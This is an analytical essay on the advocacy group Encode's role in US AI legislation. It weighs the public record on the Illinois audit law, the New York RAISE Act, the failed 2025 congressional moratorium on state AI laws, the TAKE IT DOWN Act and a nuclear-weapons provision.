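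The audits drew most of the opposition. The American Innovators Network called them an expensive burden on start-ups with few or no lawyers. That objection is weak because the duty begins at $500 million in revenue, although the network's director argued that more companies would reach that threshold as AI grew. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, objected more persuasively that the first draft would have let his next-door neighbour act as an auditor. Later amendments specified who could conduct an audit and what it should contain.

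*Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) lists the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans as having asked for those amendments, but not Encode. WTTW News's account of the signing doesn't mention Encode either, nor does the release from the Illinois Senate Democrats, which quotes Anthropic and the Transparency Coalition. Encode's page adds only that its staff "appeared by Governor Pritzker at the signing ceremony". Encode may have done useful work in private, but on the public record the Secure AI Project has a much stronger claim to have shaped this law.

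The Illinois bill didn't need much help to pass. The Senate approved it 52-5 and the House unanimously. The audit requirement was the part most at risk, and it stayed in the bill with the support of the two AI companies that had lobbied hardest over the bill.

### OpenAI changes its position

OpenAI's support was new. It had opposed third-party audits during the fight over SB 53, and as late as April 2026 it was backing a different Illinois bill, SB 3444. That bill would have shielded AI companies from liability for catastrophic harm if they met basic transparency requirements. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on liability bills in other states, told Fortune (2026) that the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible".

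In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the liability shield in SB 3444. She said that OpenAI had testified for the bill to help align state and national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the shield for approval. Her account is generous to the company, since the bill's own sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI then endorsed SB 315, apparently the first state bill requiring audits that it had supported.

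Revanur was careful about claiming credit for this. She thought that OpenAI's researchers had started to notice its political work and complain about it, that outside pressure was beginning to have an effect, and that executives could see their earlier strategy failing. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI explained that matching state laws could serve as a national standard until Congress acted, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that Leading the Future's advocacy arm moved later than OpenAI, expressing support for SB 315 only after the legislature had passed it.

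### Does one state's law make the next easier?

Revanur argues that California's example made Encode's job easier in New York and then in Illinois, because once one governor has won praise for signing an AI law and one legislature has withstood the lobbying, others feel safer following. If she is right, Encode can claim a little of the credit for both laws through its better-documented work in California.

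The dates support only part of this for New York. The legislature passed the RAISE Act more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so that law cannot explain the vote. SB 1047 may help explain the vote, since Bores set out to revive some of that bill's ideas. SB 53 mattered later, when the RAISE Act was with Hochul. In *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, a statement issued the day Newsom signed SB 53, Gounardes and Bores (2025) argued that California had shown such safeguards to be possible. But they had drawn a similar lesson in August from AI companies' agreement to follow the European Union's code of practice, so California was not their only precedent.

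SB 53 also gave Hochul a weaker text to demand. The 80,000 Hours interviewer had asked Revanur whether a modest Californian law might weaken standards elsewhere, and Revanur answered that Illinois had just raised them. Both had a point, since California's example probably made a New York law more likely, but it also helped to remove the RAISE Act's ban on dangerous releases and cut its fines by nine-tenths.

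In Illinois, the argument is stronger. Legislators modelled SB 315 on the two earlier laws, and OpenAI said it supported the bill partly because the three would match. Company support therefore stemmed partly from the earlier laws, which had given the companies a framework they preferred to differing state rules. But legislators also had other reasons to act. They had held two long hearings on nearly four dozen AI bills, and Didech pointed to a mass shooting he described as inspired by AI, an AI-assisted attack on a water utility, and Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had judged too dangerous to release to the public. Illinois would probably have passed some kind of AI law in 2026 even if California had never acted, though it might have looked quite different.

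The final RAISE Act has nearly the same rule on internal deployment as California's SB 53. Revanur says the rule survived in California mainly because of Encode's negotiating. If she is right, Encode's clearest effect on New York's law came from its earlier work on SB 53.

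## Congress: the 2025 moratorium and the deepfake laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The moratorium was a short passage in President Trump's tax and spending bill. Under it, no state or city could "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or automated decision systems, according to the text quoted in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, an article by the Transparency Coalition.

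*Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, points out that the ban covered existing laws as well as new ones and put no federal rules in their place. The House exempted criminal laws and any law that would "facilitate" AI. Alvarez thought the second exemption almost unworkable, because someone would have had to decide whether each state law helped AI or restricted it.

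The idea for the moratorium came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank. Supporters feared that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies in their race with China. They had some reason to worry about the number of bills. R Street's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* counts more than 1,000 AI bills across the country in the first five months of 2025, nearly all in the states.

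### How the moratorium failed

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one through a process called reconciliation, which takes a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. But the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps policy that has little to do with money out of such bills. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants.

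The change drew new opposition. Cruz meant the condition to apply to $500 million of new money, but opponents read the text as putting the whole $42.5 billion broadband programme at risk for any state that took a share and kept regulating AI. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republicans objected to the threat to those grants, and that others wanted to keep their own states' AI laws. Cruz's version also dropped the exemption for criminal laws. Alvarez gives the example of a Utah law against AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which the Senate text could have blocked.

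The loudest Republican opponent was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against voice cloning. On Sunday 29 June she agreed to a compromise with Cruz that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of a performer's likeness. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how the deal collapsed. That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis arguing that the exemptions might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders on Monday, while the right-wing podcaster Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly called her office. By late Monday she had abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium.

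The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* confirms the count. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

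The size of the vote overstates senators' opposition to the moratorium. Alvarez, who opposed it himself, attributes its failure to the drafting and the awkward changes needed to fit it into a budget bill, rather than to nearly every senator disliking the idea. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, Cruz could see that he would lose, and his colleagues had no reason to go on record supporting a measure that was going to fail.

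The outcome may also not have depended on Blackburn. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as Republicans who had rebelled, and Susan Collins co-sponsored the amendment. Those four and the 47 members of the Democratic caucus would have made 51, enough to remove the moratorium without her. But some of them might have accepted the compromise, especially as Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", according to Cruz in IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

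### The later attempts

Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws that November. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were circulating new language, which was likely to be added to the annual defence bill. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, quotes Trump's declaration that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". After the attempt began, LawAI noted that the proposal's backers had still not published a text. This time they needed 60 votes in the Senate, and Congress passed the defence bill in December without the provision.

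Trump signed an executive order instead, on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some of the broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Butler's group said the agency also lacks that power.

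Butler may be right about the legal question, but a state can weaken its AI law without losing in court. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Musk's xAI.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Some in industry, civil society and the labour movement opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

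In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says the bill would require the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. In exchange, states could not place new obligations on developers in those areas, though they could still protect children and regulate the people and companies that use AI. The moratorium offered no federal protections in return for limiting the states' power. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees.

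The debate over preemption is now moving in the states' favour. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but let stricter ones stand. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law that broadly overrides state AI laws.

### Did Encode build the coalition?

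The first public record of the coalition is a letter to congressional leaders, which Common Sense Media (2025) announced on 21 May 2025. Seventy-seven organisations signed it. Common Sense Media, a large children's advocacy group, said it had led the effort along with Encode, the children's group Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. By 28 June the letter had more than 140 signatories, and Encode (2025) issued a release that listed its own name first. The order of names in a press release is weak evidence of who did the work, but both organisations agree that Encode was among the four leaders.

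Blackburn shared the letter that same day and cited the number of high-school students who knew a victim of AI-made sexual images. The next day she struck her deal with Cruz. The letter may have strengthened her objections, but it did not stop her from compromising. LawAI's analysis and the conservative telephone campaign came as she changed her mind, so they deserve more credit for that decision.

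A second letter, from 260 state legislators, was more impressive politically, because 130 of them were Republicans and every state was represented. The Transparency Coalition says it organised the letter with Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. Encode claimed less in its own statement, which credited the letter to the two legislators who led it, Brandon Guffey of South Carolina and Liz Larson of South Dakota.

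The best outside support for Encode's claim to credit comes from Transformer, which judged that without the campaigning of "Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, LawAI and others", Blackburn might not have changed her mind. But it called the result a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety. Blackburn had been ready to accept a moratorium that spared laws on child safety and performers' rights, and Transformer guessed that one aimed only at laws like SB 1047 would have passed. If so, Encode helped defeat the moratorium by joining people with other concerns, and the laws on catastrophic risk survived because Cruz's proposal also threatened many other laws.

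Journalists who looked at the Republican side gave a different account. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) credits a campaign by conservative governors, legislators, think tanks and activists, and does not mention Encode. Davis said he had texted Trump urging him to stay neutral. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a claim that Bannon's programme played a key part in turning Blackburn against the moratorium. These claims of credit deserve the same suspicion as Encode's. The breadth of the opposition is easier to establish. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* counts 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents, and The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) adds the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National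 Association of Evangelicals.

Governors could see without help from Encode, a group of about ten people, that Congress was taking away their powers. Revanur argues that Encode mattered because such different opponents would not all have found one another without somebody to coordinate them. She told 80,000 Hours that Billen runs monthly calls for hundreds of allies, and that a year of working together had built enough trust for partners to ask Encode about a disputed line in a bill instead of rejecting it. Her account is plausible, and this kind of work leaves few public traces, but she is describing her own colleague's work.

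Revanur granted that it is much easier to unite people with different aims against a common enemy than in favour of the same proposal. Cruz's moratorium was unusually easy to unite against because it offered nothing in return. Uniting the coalition against the FRONTIER Act is harder, because some members may decide that national audits are worth the trade-off.

Encode and five other groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and Public Citizen, had backed a petition urging Trahan not to co-sponsor a ban on state AI laws. It gathered more than 3,800 signatures in Massachusetts. She went on to co-sponsor the FRONTIER Act. Her later support for a federal floor is closer to what the groups wanted, but Democrats had won the House by then, which is enough to explain the shift.

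Encode has also tried to give Republican states more AI laws of their own to defend. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) found that Encode and the Secure AI Project had hired lobbyists in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah before Republicans there introduced bills requiring AI companies to publish safety plans. The two groups spent nearly $50,000 in Nebraska in under three months, and Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of the Utah bill's author. The Examiner presents this as left-wing money entering conservative politics. Its records show that the groups sought influence, but hiring a lobbyist shortly before a bill appears is ordinary practice and does not show who wrote the bill.

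Encode has a solid record on the first of the three questions about credit. It helped to lead one letter and organise another, and Transformer named it among the groups that mattered. On the second question, no senator's vote can be traced to Encode. The argument that exposed the weakness in the compromise came from LawAI, and Transformer does not say which groups brought that argument to the Senate.

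The moratorium would probably have failed or shrunk even without Encode, because it had to survive the Byrd Rule, a Republican revolt and the objections of most states' attorneys general. But the compromise came within a day or two of a vote, and the contest was close enough that an extra organiser could have mattered. Encode can fairly be said to have helped build the opposition, but saying it "built" the opposition would leave out Common Sense Media and Americans for Responsible Innovation, and give Encode credit for governors and conservative activists who organised themselves.

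### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025, two days before the coalition published its first letter. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish sexual images of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. The Act also punishes threats to publish such images. Encode's statement that the Act "makes deepfake pornography a federal crime" is slightly too broad, because the Act does not criminalise making a deepfake of an adult and keeping it private.

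Websites and apps that host users' posts must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and make reasonable efforts to find copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this rule. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a request system, so the rule has been in force for little more than six months.

Encode records one specific contribution on its older website, a bipartisan event on Capitol Hill with Senators Cruz, Dick Durbin and Amy Klobuchar and Francesca Mani, a student who had been a victim of deepfakes. The event promoted the TAKE IT DOWN Act and a companion bill, the DEFIANCE Act. It may have helped to win attention for the bills, but Encode did not have to persuade the senators, because Cruz and Klobuchar wrote the first bill and Durbin wrote the second.

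The Act had supporters far more powerful than Encode. Melania Trump campaigned for it and held a meeting about it at the Capitol, and Meta, Google and Snap backed it. Mani and Elliston Berry, a Texas student whose case had led Cruz to take up the issue, told their stories in public. The Senate passed the bill without a recorded objection, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2.

The serious opposition came from free-speech groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They feared that people would use the removal rule against lawful images, and that platforms with 48 hours to decide would delete images before checking the complaints. Trump had given them an example when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

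Supporters answered that copies of an image spread within hours, that a request must include a signed statement made in good faith, and that the criminal offence has exceptions, including one for matters of public concern. These points defend the criminal part well but the removal rule less well, because the Act shields platforms that wrongly delete a lawful image in good faith and sets no specific penalty for a false request. Encode supported the Act, and Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Calvin weighs every child-safety bill Encode considers against free speech.

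The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue the people who make or share sexual deepfakes of them. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The Senate passed it again in January 2026. Encode's list of recent wins, updated after the Illinois signing in July 2026, does not include the bill, so it had presumably not become law by then. Neither that list nor the older one names a state deepfake law.

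Encode had a documented but small role in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. No clause can be traced to Encode, and the Act would almost certainly have passed without it, because the president's wife, the largest platforms and almost every member of Congress supported it. The campaign may have been more useful to Encode for the people it involved than for its effect on the Act. Guffey had won Trump's praise for promoting the Act shortly before he led the state legislators' letter against the moratorium, and Blackburn cited deepfakes of schoolchildren when she shared the coalition's letter. But Cruz, the Act's author, supported the moratorium.

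### The nuclear provision

Encode claims more credit on nuclear weapons, an issue with fewer groups involved. The defence act for fiscal 2025 states that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that a human must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Encode calls this "our provision" and says it led a coalition of experts to develop and pass it. Sunny Gandhi's contributor biography in Tech Policy Press says he "spearheaded" the effort, but that is not independent reporting. The act credits no outside group. The claim is still believable, because a small group can get a short statement of policy into a very long bill when few others are asking. The request was also an easy one, since the Pentagon had committed in 2022 to keeping a human in control of such decisions, and members of both parties had proposed in 2023 to write that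 into law. Encode may well have turned an existing policy into a statute, but it did not create the policy.
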